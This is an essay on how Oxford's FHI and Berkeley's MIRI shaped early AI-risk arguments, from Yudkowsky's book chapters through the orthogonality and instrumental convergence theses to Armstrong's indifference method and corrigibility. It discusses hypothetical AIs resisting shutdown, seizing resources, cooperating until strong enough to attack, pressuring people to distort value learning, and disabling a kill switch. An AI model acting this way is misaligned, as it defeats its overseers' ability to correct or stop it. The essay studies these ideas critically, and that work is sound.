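MIRI says that progress in Oxford contributed to a workshop on the same topics in Berkeley three weeks later, which led to seven technical reports. Thirteen people attended the Berkeley workshop, none of them from FHI, and only Fallenstein, Wheeler and Yudkowsky had also been in Oxford. It is therefore hard to say how much of the work in the seven reports began at FHI.

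MIRI also expected to hire two participants from its 2013 workshops, but did not name them in its review. One was probably Fallenstein, whom MIRI's lists place at Bristol in May 2014 and at MIRI a year later. But Fallenstein had already attended the April and July workshops, so MIRI did not need the Oxford meeting to find him or her. Leike, by contrast, went to FHI. Timelines lists him as a researcher there by 2016, but does not link the job to the workshop.

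### The 2014 workshop on a technical agenda

In July 2014 FHI hosted another workshop with MIRI, this time to develop a technical agenda for AI safety (a list of research problems worth solving). An FHI notice names eight people. It lists Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord under FHI, and Dewey under the Oxford programme that Bostrom also directed. The others were Katja Grace of MIRI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

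Grace, a forecaster, was the only participant listed under MIRI. Christiano had attended several of MIRI's mathematics workshops, so he could speak about the technical problems from experience. The notice says the group produced research ideas, comments on topics in the agenda, and strategic considerations for choosing among topics, but it does not include any of them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded AI safety research, later thanked the "MIRIxOxford research workshop" in a guide for potential grantees. The institute credited Nate Soares and MIRI with the technical agenda, and the Oxford workshop with analysing and expanding it. If this was the July meeting, as seems likely, FHI's researchers and their guests were helping to develop a programme that had started in Berkeley.

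## What did Singularity Institute authors publish in academic books?

Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, an FHI research associate, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters and argued in the book for the kind of research in MIRI's technical agenda, six years before FHI hosted a workshop on that agenda. Singularity Institute authors later published in two more academic books, one from Springer and one from Cambridge, neither of which had an editor at Oxford.

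### An author without a degree

Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, but an edited book requires neither, because its editors choose the contributors. It is unclear exactly how he came to be invited, but the most likely explanation is that Bostrom knew him from the mailing lists they had both been on for years. The invitation did not come from Overcoming Bias, because Yudkowsky had nearly finished both chapters five months before the blog began. On 4 June 2006 he sent drafts to SL4, the Extropians and several other lists, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*).

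In the same message he called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to send readers to it instead of to his earlier work. So he intended the chapter, written for an Oxford book, to serve as the Singularity Institute's introduction to the subject.

### The case for taking AI seriously

Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) starts with the danger of believing too early that one understands AI. People often make this mistake by imagining an AI as a person. They predict one another by asking what they would do in the other's place, which works because human brains are so similar. An AI could have a completely different design, and would have no pity or resentment unless something in that design produced them. This is close to what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that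 almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Yudkowsky then describes intelligence as the power to steer the future towards a narrow range of outcomes. If a friend drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee a superintelligent AI's actions but still expect it to achieve its goals. The definition usefully leaves out consciousness and emotion. But you can predict the end of the drive only because you know where your friend is going, and an AI's goals may be the hardest thing to know.

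Yudkowsky next turned to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and added a contrast between AI and people. Discoveries have helped people make further discoveries, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite its own cognitive functions, so he thought its intelligence might rise extremely fast.

He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court, to show how a slow build-up can end in a fast reaction. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The doubling took this long only because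 a small fraction of the neutrons emerge several seconds late. Without this delay, the intensity would have doubled about every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

Yudkowsky concludes that the pace of AI research may not indicate the speed of a finished AI, just as the years physicists spent building the reactor did not indicate how fast it would run. He also says there is a huge difference between an improvement that leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements and one that leads to 1.0006.

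### Does the reactor comparison hold?

The arithmetic about the threshold is right. If *k* is 0.9994, a single improvement sets off a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements, and then stops. If *k* stays at 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Researchers who improve their system a little at a time could therefore see its behavior change abruptly.

However, *k* measures growth per round, not per minute. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. That is two minutes if a round takes a tenth of a second, as in Fermi's reactor, but 22 years if each round of AI improvement takes a week of training and testing. Crossing the threshold produces an explosion only if the rounds are short or *k* is well above 1, and we can't infer either for AI from the reactor.

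The comparison also works best if *k* stays roughly constant, which it won't if improvements get harder to find. Suppose *k* is 1.5 in the first round and falls by 0.1 each round. One improvement then leads to about 3.6 improvements in the fifth round, and the number starts to fall in the seventh.

Fermi could also calculate *k* in advance, which nobody could do for AI. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still treated the returns from investing intelligence in more intelligence as an open question that had received little attention. The answer may depend on how much of the work people still do. Forethought's later analysis, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to cases that start with humans doing almost all the work. In those cases, human speed would limit each round. I think the reactor is a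 good counterexample to the claim that gradual research must produce gradual results, but it is not evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Why people misjudge large risks

Yudkowsky's other chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), reviews experiments on human error. He wanted people who estimate global risks to know how unreliable their estimates are likely to be.

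In one experiment, subjects answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions in total by giving ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values. About 20 of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In another, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. Two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the added detail made the story more believable.

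People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People also take their cue from others. When smoke came under a door, 75% of subjects who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two people working for the experimenters sat with them and ignored it. Yudkowsky suggests something similar may be happening when people ask why nobody else is worried about human extinction.

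These biases can push estimates in opposite directions. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one, but a vivid story about an AI takeover could make them overestimate that particular risk. Yudkowsky includes his own mistakes. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, a forecast he calls "complete gibberish". He also warns that people who learn about biases often look for them only in their opponents. He leaves the question of whether machine intelligence would rise quickly to the AI chapter, writing that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve".

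The two chapters show a few traces of editing. The AI chapter was called "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk" in June 2006 and had a longer title in print. In the biases chapter, a footnote credits Ćirković with pointing out that the Toba supereruption, around 73,000 BCE, may count as a near-extinction. The August 2006 draft of that chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2006), has the same opening sentences as the printed version. By the Singularity Institute's own later count, its staff had only four peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011, including these two chapters.

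### The ethics chapter with Bostrom

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote a chapter, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. Keith Frankish of the Open University and William Ramsey of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, edited the handbook, so Bostrom did not choose the contributors this time. The chapter begins with ordinary software and ends with superintelligence.

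Bostrom and Yudkowsky's first example is a bank that uses a machine-learning system to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the system isn't given applicants' race. However, its approval rate for black applicants has been falling, possibly because it uses addresses as a stand-in for race. An inspector may be able to find this out if the system is a simple decision tree, but it could be nearly impossible with a complicated neural network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want systems that make socially important decisions to be *transparent*, or open to inspection. They also want these systems to be *predictable* to the people they affect so that those people can plan, which is also why courts follow precedent.

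More capable systems are harder to predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had to give up predicting its individual moves, because a machine limited to moves they could foresee would have played no better than they did. They could still predict that its moves would aim at winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the safety of a more general AI would similarly depend on checking what the system is trying to do, since nobody could list everything it might do. As in the airport example, it is difficult to know what the goal is.

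The rest of the chapter asks what people might owe to machines. A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common grounds for this: sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and sapience, which includes self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. They then propose two principles:

- Substrate non-discrimination: if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
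- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

Under these principles, being made of silicon or built in a factory would not by itself lower a being's moral status. The creators of an AI could still have special duties to it, as parents have to their own children. But both principles are conditional. Someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious could accept them and still deny moral status to every computer, because no computer would meet the condition. The principles also don't help anyone find out whether a particular machine feels anything.

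The chapter also considers minds that run at different speeds. A minute of pain would feel like almost 17 hours to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the felt duration is what matters.

A reader in *LINK*, an online discussion of the 2011 draft, guessed that Bostrom had written the parts on moral status and unusual minds and Yudkowsky the parts on present-day software, general AI and superintelligence. That division would fit their other work. Another reader searched the draft for "friendly", Yudkowsky's own term in his main subject, and found nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have left it out to suit academic readers, though neither said so. The book appeared three years after the draft, and MIRI announced it in *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2014).

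### A book without an Oxford editor

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and two other editors asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others to make claims about a technological singularity testable against evidence. The four editors worked at Essex, Dartmouth, Twente and William Paterson University. Springer published the collection with a 2012 copyright date. Most of its 20 chapters have critical replies, and one part is devoted to sceptics.

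Current or former Singularity Institute staff wrote three chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses*. Luke Muehlhauser wrote one with Anna Salamon and another with Louie Helm, the latter on why human values are hard to specify for a machine. The third, Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", was a shortened version of his 2008 chapter, according to MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013). Joshua Fox, a research associate, co-wrote a fourth. The institute could therefore publish in an academic book without an editor from FHI, although some of that work had first appeared in a book Bostrom edited.

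In January 2011 the book's website carried an abstract for "The Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" by Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*. In print the authors were Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Bostrom appeared only in the acknowledgments. It is unclear why he was no longer an author. They kept part of the joint text, including an almost unchanged sentence stating that humans are probably not near the ceiling of possible intelligence but merely the first such intelligence to evolve.

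### What Muehlhauser and Salamon argued

Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow it. They also argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They define intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used.

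On the first claim, they review ways of predicting AI and find none reliable. One of their models treats each year since the field's founding conference in 1956 as the toss of a weighted coin that decides whether AI arrives. If the chance had been 10% a year, 56 years without AI would have had a probability of 0.3%. At 1% a year, the probability would have been 57%. Past failure is good evidence against AI arriving next year, but weak evidence about whether to expect it in two centuries or two million years. They conclude that nobody should be 90% confident either that AI will come this century or that it won't, and admit that this judgement is not scientific.

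They support the second claim by listing advantages that software has over brains. Software can run on more and faster hardware and copy its skills exactly, and programmers can edit it. They add that almost any advanced AI would have reason to improve itself, whatever its goals. In a footnote that draws on Robin Hanson's work, they consider what happens while people still do part of the design work. Suppose the AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Raising the AI's share from 50% to 51% then makes the whole process only about 2% faster, but going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed, and at 100% the human bottleneck disappears. This example is more informative than the reactor because it shows how much of the work the AI must take over before progress becomes very fast. It also gives a reason to expect delay, since the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

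Their recommendation is to make progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, because the first superhuman AI may leave no second chance.

Hanson wrote the reply printed after the chapter. He objected that Muehlhauser and Salamon treat their worry as special to AI when it follows from faster change in general. As change speeds up, people live to see younger generations with more power and different values, and conflict with them becomes more likely whether or not they are machines. He had already made this objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon answer that version in a footnote, saying that this conflict could wipe out the whole species, while earlier ones could wipe out only a people. The stakes do differ, but that makes AI a special case only if an intelligence explosion is likely and the resulting AI would not care about humans, which Muehlhauser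 and Salamon have to establish with their second and third claims.

Other replies in the book raised similar doubts. Peter Bishop, responding to Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), thought further development was probable but saw no way to know whether it would be explosive.

### What readers and reviewers changed

The clearest change in substance from the 2011 abstract to the printed chapter concerns takeoff speed. In the abstract, Salamon and Bostrom wrote that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff "appears comparatively small, although non-negligible". In the chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon mention the debate over takeoff speed but decline to discuss it. The chapter is more cautious, but it leaves out the question on which much of the danger depends. The change may be due to the new co-author, the reviewers or a lack of space.

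Smaller changes are easier to trace because Muehlhauser posted drafts on LessWrong. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, he asked for comments during peer review. One reader rewrote a passage about why uncertainty does not excuse people from making predictions, and the new wording went into the book almost unchanged. Another noticed that, by the chapter's own definition, extra hardware gives a machine more power to achieve its goals but not more intelligence. The printed version includes this point in a footnote.

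Other requests had less effect. A reader of an earlier draft, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, which Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2011), complained that its opening sentence, that humans may create human-level AI this century, conveyed very little, but the sentence stayed. The phrase "a significant probability" also stayed, although a later reader had asked for actual probabilities. The authors also thank anonymous reviewers, but those reviewers' comments are not public, so only the improvements that came from LessWrong can be credited to anyone in particular.

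## How did the argument about what an AI would want develop between them?

Yudkowsky's 2008 warning against imagining an AI as a person was part of a longer argument about what an AI would want. The argument is that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to do things that endanger people. People in California and Oxford added to this argument in turn from 2001, until the heads of the two institutes published a short version together in 2014.

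### From Friendly AI to paperclips

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published by the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) traced stories about rebellious machines to human social instincts. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so an AI that did not evolve need not be selfish. He ruled out safety methods that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, arguing that they would fail in the long term.

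He also discussed an imagined sceptic's scenario, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by converting the whole solar system into computers to do so. His reply was fairly optimistic. He wrote that the scenario alarms people because they can all tell that this behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how they make that judgement might avoid the problem. Taken alone, this reply is incomplete, because an AI could understand what people want and still not act on it.

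In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper with the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom distinguished understanding ethics from caring about it. He thought a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. But its designers would choose its original motivations, and they might make it serve only themselves or make a mistake. Yudkowsky had published first, but the dates alone don't show how much of this Bostrom took from him.

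### Omohundro's drives

The paperclip story is about one badly chosen goal. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who later gave a keynote in Oxford, argued that nearly every goal leads to similar trouble. He presented an early version of the argument at the Singularity Institute's 2007 Summit (Omohundro, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007) and published it in full as *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) in the proceedings of a 2008 conference. By "drives" he meant tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

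His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it will try to stop them even if it has no survival instinct. Better software and more computers would improve its play, so it has reason to rewrite itself and, even without greed, to take other people's machines. If someone replaced its goal, its future self would neglect chess, so it will protect its current goal.

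Omohundro also argued that such systems would come to act as if they were maximising a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in a circle and end up no better off. A theorem in economics shows that only agents who behave like expected-utility maximisers are safe from such losses, so Omohundro expected self-improving AI systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences in advance.

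Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that an AI will protect its utility function, and credited one of them to Carl Shulman. In that exception, an agent in a conflict might gain by giving itself a real desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and letting its opponent see the change, because its threat would then be believable. Omohundro said that comments from several people, Shulman in particular, had also led him to expand the paper.

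### Shulman's reply

Shulman, by then writing for the Singularity Institute, took up the last step of the argument in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010). An AI with a use for people's resources does not necessarily have a reason to attack them, because it might lose. What matters is how the expected value of attacking compares with the value of cooperating. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning, and *W*, *F* and *C* are the utilities it gives to winning, failing and cooperating, it prefers to attack only when

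*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*

With made-up values of 100 for winning, 0 for failing and 60 for cooperating, the AI attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If cooperating is worth 95, the threshold rises to 95%. Shulman therefore suggested building systems that people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

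The reply works well for an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, because as *p* approaches 1 the AI will attack unless cooperation is worth nearly as much as victory. An AI could also cooperate while it is weak and stop later.

### "The Superintelligent Will"

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the two halves of the argument and stated them separately. One half, the *orthogonality thesis*, is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

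He supports the thesis with Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. But he argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

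Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. In it, a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom admits a few limits to the thesis. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

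If goals can vary this much, it might seem impossible to predict what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom thinks there are at least three ways to try. People might know what goal its designers successfully gave it, or know whose brain it copies. Failing that, they can ask what would be useful for almost any goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some aims would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

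| Aim | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal could carry on instead |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones | Changing a goal could win others' trust or save storage |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better thinking leads to better decisions | Thinking has costs, and reliable advice may be available |
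| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent values | Developing it and learning to use it may cost too much |
| Resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals may already hold them, or using them may be too expensive |

The limits in the last column matter less to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. For few resources beyond those needed for the first launch, it could send out one self-copying space probe whose descendants would collect resources across much of the observable universe. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources it uses. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check its count, as long as it had no better use for them.

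Bostrom combines the two theses to argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous. Given orthogonality, we cannot assume that it will value human welfare. Even if its goal sounds harmless, such as calculating digits of pi, convergence means we cannot assume it will leave people alone, because they have resources it could use and might threaten its plans. It may cooperate while this produces more digits, but once it expects more from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". This is a good argument against relying on an AI's past cooperation. Bostrom concludes only that we cannot take safety for granted, and his argument does not put a probability on disaster.

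Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis separately and in more detail in a 2013 article. He wanted to cover machines people could actually build as well as minds that are possible in theory. If people can build human-level AI at all, he argued, they can build it with any goal, and the same is true of any superintelligent AI they could build directly or indirectly. Anyone who denies this has to believe that a rich society determined to build an efficient machine with some unpleasant goal must fail, however long it tried. That is hard to believe unless some specific obstacle exists. But Armstrong's argument, like Bostrom's, leaves open which goals people are likely to give their machines.

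### Learning what to value

If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, someone has to supply them. Daniel Dewey proposed a way to do this a year before he moved to Oxford, in *Learning What to Value* (Dewey 2011). An AI that seeks a reward signal may simply take control of the signal. Dewey instead described an agent that starts out uncertain about its own utility function and learns about it from experience. For each action *a*, it calculates

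V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | past, *a*) × [Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)]

Here *h* is a complete history of everything the agent does and observes. The first sum runs over the histories that could follow from the action. For each history, the agent calculates how likely each utility function *U* is to be the right one, given that history, and averages the functions' scores weighted by those probabilities. The designers must supply the rule P(*U* | *h*), which determines what counts as evidence about the agent's values.

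*Value learners & wireheading*, an online explanation of Dewey's agent, uses the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer at work or at home. Suppose the drone estimates a 60% chance that the customer wants it at work, and scores 10 points for the right place and 0 for the wrong one. Flying straight to work then has an expected score of 6, and flying home has 4. If the drone can phone first, losing 1 point for the delay, it will always pick the right place and score 9. The drone therefore has a reason to find out what its goal should be before acting on it, so it phones.

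The difficulty is in the rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose traffic reduces the value of a sandwich delivered to work to 6, even if the customer wants it there. Asking honestly scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 6.6. But if the rule accepts any answer as true, the drone can pressure the customer into saying "home" and score 9. Under a better rule, which ignores answers given under pressure, doing this scores only 3. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of value-learning agent have this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. He cited Dewey's paper as one of the proposals for having machines learn values, so an Oxford researcher was now trying to fix an idea that Dewey had brought with him.

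### "Why We Need Friendly AI"

In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom put the whole argument into a few pages for general readers. The paper appeared in *Think*, a philosophy magazine from Cambridge University Press, and MIRI announced it in December 2013. They first argued that AI could advance quickly. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves hard to write, there will be a lot of spare computing power by the time somebody writes it. The first human-level AI could then copy itself until AIs outnumbered people. It would also have reason to improve itself, which could start an intelligence explosion.

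Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would want the resources people depend on and would see people as a threat, so its makers must give it goals that are good for humans before it becomes too powerful to correct. They suggested giving the AI a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more and were wiser, rather than fixing today's values forever. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence with their own values, it might have preserved slavery.

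They also answered the objection that an AI could be locked away from the internet. They said this might work for a while, but it would set human intelligence against something greater, and other teams might be less careful. They answered the complaint that it was too early to do anything by pointing to research already under way at their own institutes, which they called "the two research institutes currently working most directly on this difficult problem".

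The joint article draws on earlier work by both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Its statement that intelligent planning "can be performed in the service of any goal" comes almost unchanged from Bostrom's 2012 paper, and its warning that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. It also reuses the machine that takes everyone's resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis, though no longer as a sceptic's example. But it omits most of Bostrom's qualifications. He had written in 2012 that an agent would have reason to seek unlimited resources "in many situations", whereas in the joint article a superintelligence with almost any final goal would want to take the resources people live on.

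### Objections

Bostrom disagrees with critics who expect a superintelligent AI to discover moral truths and act on them. He argues that even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning without that understanding. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) gives a more mechanical answer. If a mind is appalled by turning everything into paperclips, one can find the point where that preference entered its design and imagine a mind with the comparison reversed.

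These replies show that an intelligent mind with terrible goals is possible. They succeed partly because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, which leaves out any ability to choose goals well. He says the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. Estimating the danger from a real system also requires knowing which goals its training is likely to produce, and neither thesis covers this.

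Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that many intelligent people avoid self-improvement or turn down powerful careers, and that nobody is really an expected-utility maximiser. If an AI could have any motivation a human has, as the orthogonality thesis implies, it could be like those people. The orthogonality thesis therefore makes it harder to establish a strong version of the convergence thesis.

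The three also doubted that AI systems would be under much pressure to become perfectly consistent. People with inconsistent preferences fall for extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly in the same way. An agent might refuse to turn itself into a utility maximiser for fear of sacrificing something it had left out of the function by mistake. They accepted only a weaker form of Omohundro's claim, as Armstrong had at the 2012 Summit, but they still found his model useful, much as economists find supply and demand curves useful. Designers can use it as a baseline and explain why their own system would behave differently.

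Another weak point is the step from "this would help" to "the agent will do it". More resources nearly always help, but an agent will not seek them if the drawbacks of acquiring them outweigh the benefits. Bostrom answers this objection for a lone superintelligence with mature technology, since the drawbacks would be tiny for it. He grants that rivals complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. The argument is therefore much stronger if an intelligence explosion leaves one AI far ahead of everyone else than if many AI systems of similar ability limit one another's power.

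Researchers at MIRI later tried to formalize the intuition. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, reported that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had written a formal treatment of strategies useful for most goals. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much results of this general kind can establish, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. A theorem about agents of a certain type applies to real AI systems only if they are of that type, which has to be shown separately.

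### Did the ideas go from Berkeley to Oxford?

Most of the early ideas in this argument went from California to Oxford. "The Superintelligent Will" cites 22 works, of which five are by people connected with the Singularity Institute (two by Yudkowsky and one each by Shulman, Dewey and Peter de Blanc) and three more are by Omohundro. Bostrom called Omohundro's papers on convergence "pioneering" and said the underlying idea was the same. He also thanked Muehlhauser for comments.

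Shulman's point about commitment is the easiest part of the argument to trace. Omohundro credited him with it in 2008, and in 2012 Bostrom listed a broader version among the reasons an agent might change its own goals, citing Shulman's 2010 paper. Shulman also presented related work at a seminar in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where he argued that groups of related programs might evolve to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, much as social insects do. According to the notice for the talk, he was an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm.

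Ideas also passed from Oxford back to California. Bostrom had written about badly chosen goals four years before Omohundro's Summit talk, and he gave the two theses their exact wording and most of their qualifications. Muehlhauser drew on Bostrom as well as on Omohundro and Dewey in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, his 2012 chapter with Louie Helm. By 2015 Bensinger, writing for MIRI, was introducing readers to Omohundro's idea under Bostrom's name for it.

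## How did an Oxford idea about indifference become MIRI's corrigibility research?

Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because it can't play chess once it is off. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove that reason without changing the machine's other goals. He published it as a five-page FHI technical report, apparently before FHI employed him. Four years later, researchers at MIRI used his method as the starting point for work on *corrigibility*, an AI's tendency to cooperate when its makers correct it or shut it down.

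### Armstrong's correction

Armstrong imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it has turned against people. This doesn't make the AI safe, because if an explosion would keep it from its goal, it has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard first. Armstrong thought a superintelligence would find this only slightly harder than rebelling with no guard.

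Armstrong's method uses the AI's own estimates, so the designers don't need to understand its goals. If they instead tried to make destruction worth exactly as much to the AI as a successful rebellion, they would have to know how much it would gain by rebelling, and if they knew that, they could simply make rebellion worthless to it.

Let X be an event with two outcomes. In the simplest case the explosives go off if X = 1 and fail if X = 0. Take all the possible worlds with the same history up to X, and call them E₁ if X = 1 and E₀ if X = 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the AI's average utilities in the two groups, weighted by probability. To make the AI indifferent, add a constant *c* to every world in E₁ so that the averages match:

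U(E₁) + *c* = U(E₀), so *c* = U(E₀) − U(E₁)

If *u* is the original utility function, the corrected function *v* for any world ω in E₁ is

*v*(ω) = *u*(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

In every other world, *v* equals *u*. The utility of every world in E₁ changes by the same amount, so the AI still ranks those worlds in the same order.

Suppose a rebelling AI gets a utility of 100 if it can carry on and 0 if the explosives destroy it. The guard will certainly press the detonator, which works 90% of the time. Cutting the wires first would prevent an explosion, but the delay would reduce the AI's utility to 80.

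| Plan | Before the correction | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the detonator | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100 |
| Cut the wires first | 80 | 80 |

Before the correction, the AI cuts the wires. The correction adds 100 − 0 = 100 to the utility of worlds with an explosion, so the AI leaves the wires alone. It still rebels, but the guard can probably destroy it.

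The AI acts exactly as if it were certain the explosives will fail, without having to believe anything false. It still knows that they will probably go off.

Armstrong wanted X to depend on something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI couldn't change. This would also keep the formula from dividing zero by zero, which would happen if the AI worked out in advance that X = 0 was impossible. He was less sure about an AI that rewrites itself. He expected it to keep the correction but warned that it might undermine the correction's purpose in other ways, for instance by raising the value of rebellion in worlds where X never happens.

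Armstrong cites only three works in the report. One is a paper on confined AI that he was writing with Bostrom, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. The other two are Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, so the problem Armstrong was trying to solve at Oxford had come largely from California.

### What LessWrong readers noticed

The report got little attention on LessWrong until someone posted a link to it there in 2011. Armstrong thanked the poster and said he should have done it himself. Some readers struggled with the notation, but they soon found several of the difficulties that later papers would make precise.

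One reader asked whether an indifferent AI might blow itself up, since that is easier than doing its job. The answer was that the AI gains nothing by pressing the detonator, so it would press it only for some other reason, such as a bribe. But the explosives could no longer deter the AI from misbehaving, because it would not treat them as a threat. One suggestion was to add a second set of explosives that the AI did care about.

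Other readers worried about what the AI would be doing when it was destroyed. An AI that plans as if the explosives were duds might take charge of aircraft or an unstable nuclear reactor without preparing for its sudden destruction, and the guard would then be afraid to use the detonator.

Another reader expected that the hard part would be getting the AI to build the same safeguard into its successors. Someone replied that an AI indifferent to explosions would have no reason to build successors that cared about them. This answers only half of the worry, because the AI would also have no reason to put any effort into making its successors easy to stop. MIRI later proved a version of this.

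### From a detonator to corrigibility

In a 2014 LessWrong post, Nate Soares of MIRI announced a technical report on corrigibility, which he called a new subfield of Friendly AI research. He said that he, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had written the report in collaboration with Armstrong. The name came from Robert Miles, who had suggested "corrigible reasoning" in a Facebook discussion that May. Yudkowsky later thought he had coined the word himself, but changed his mind when someone found the Facebook thread.

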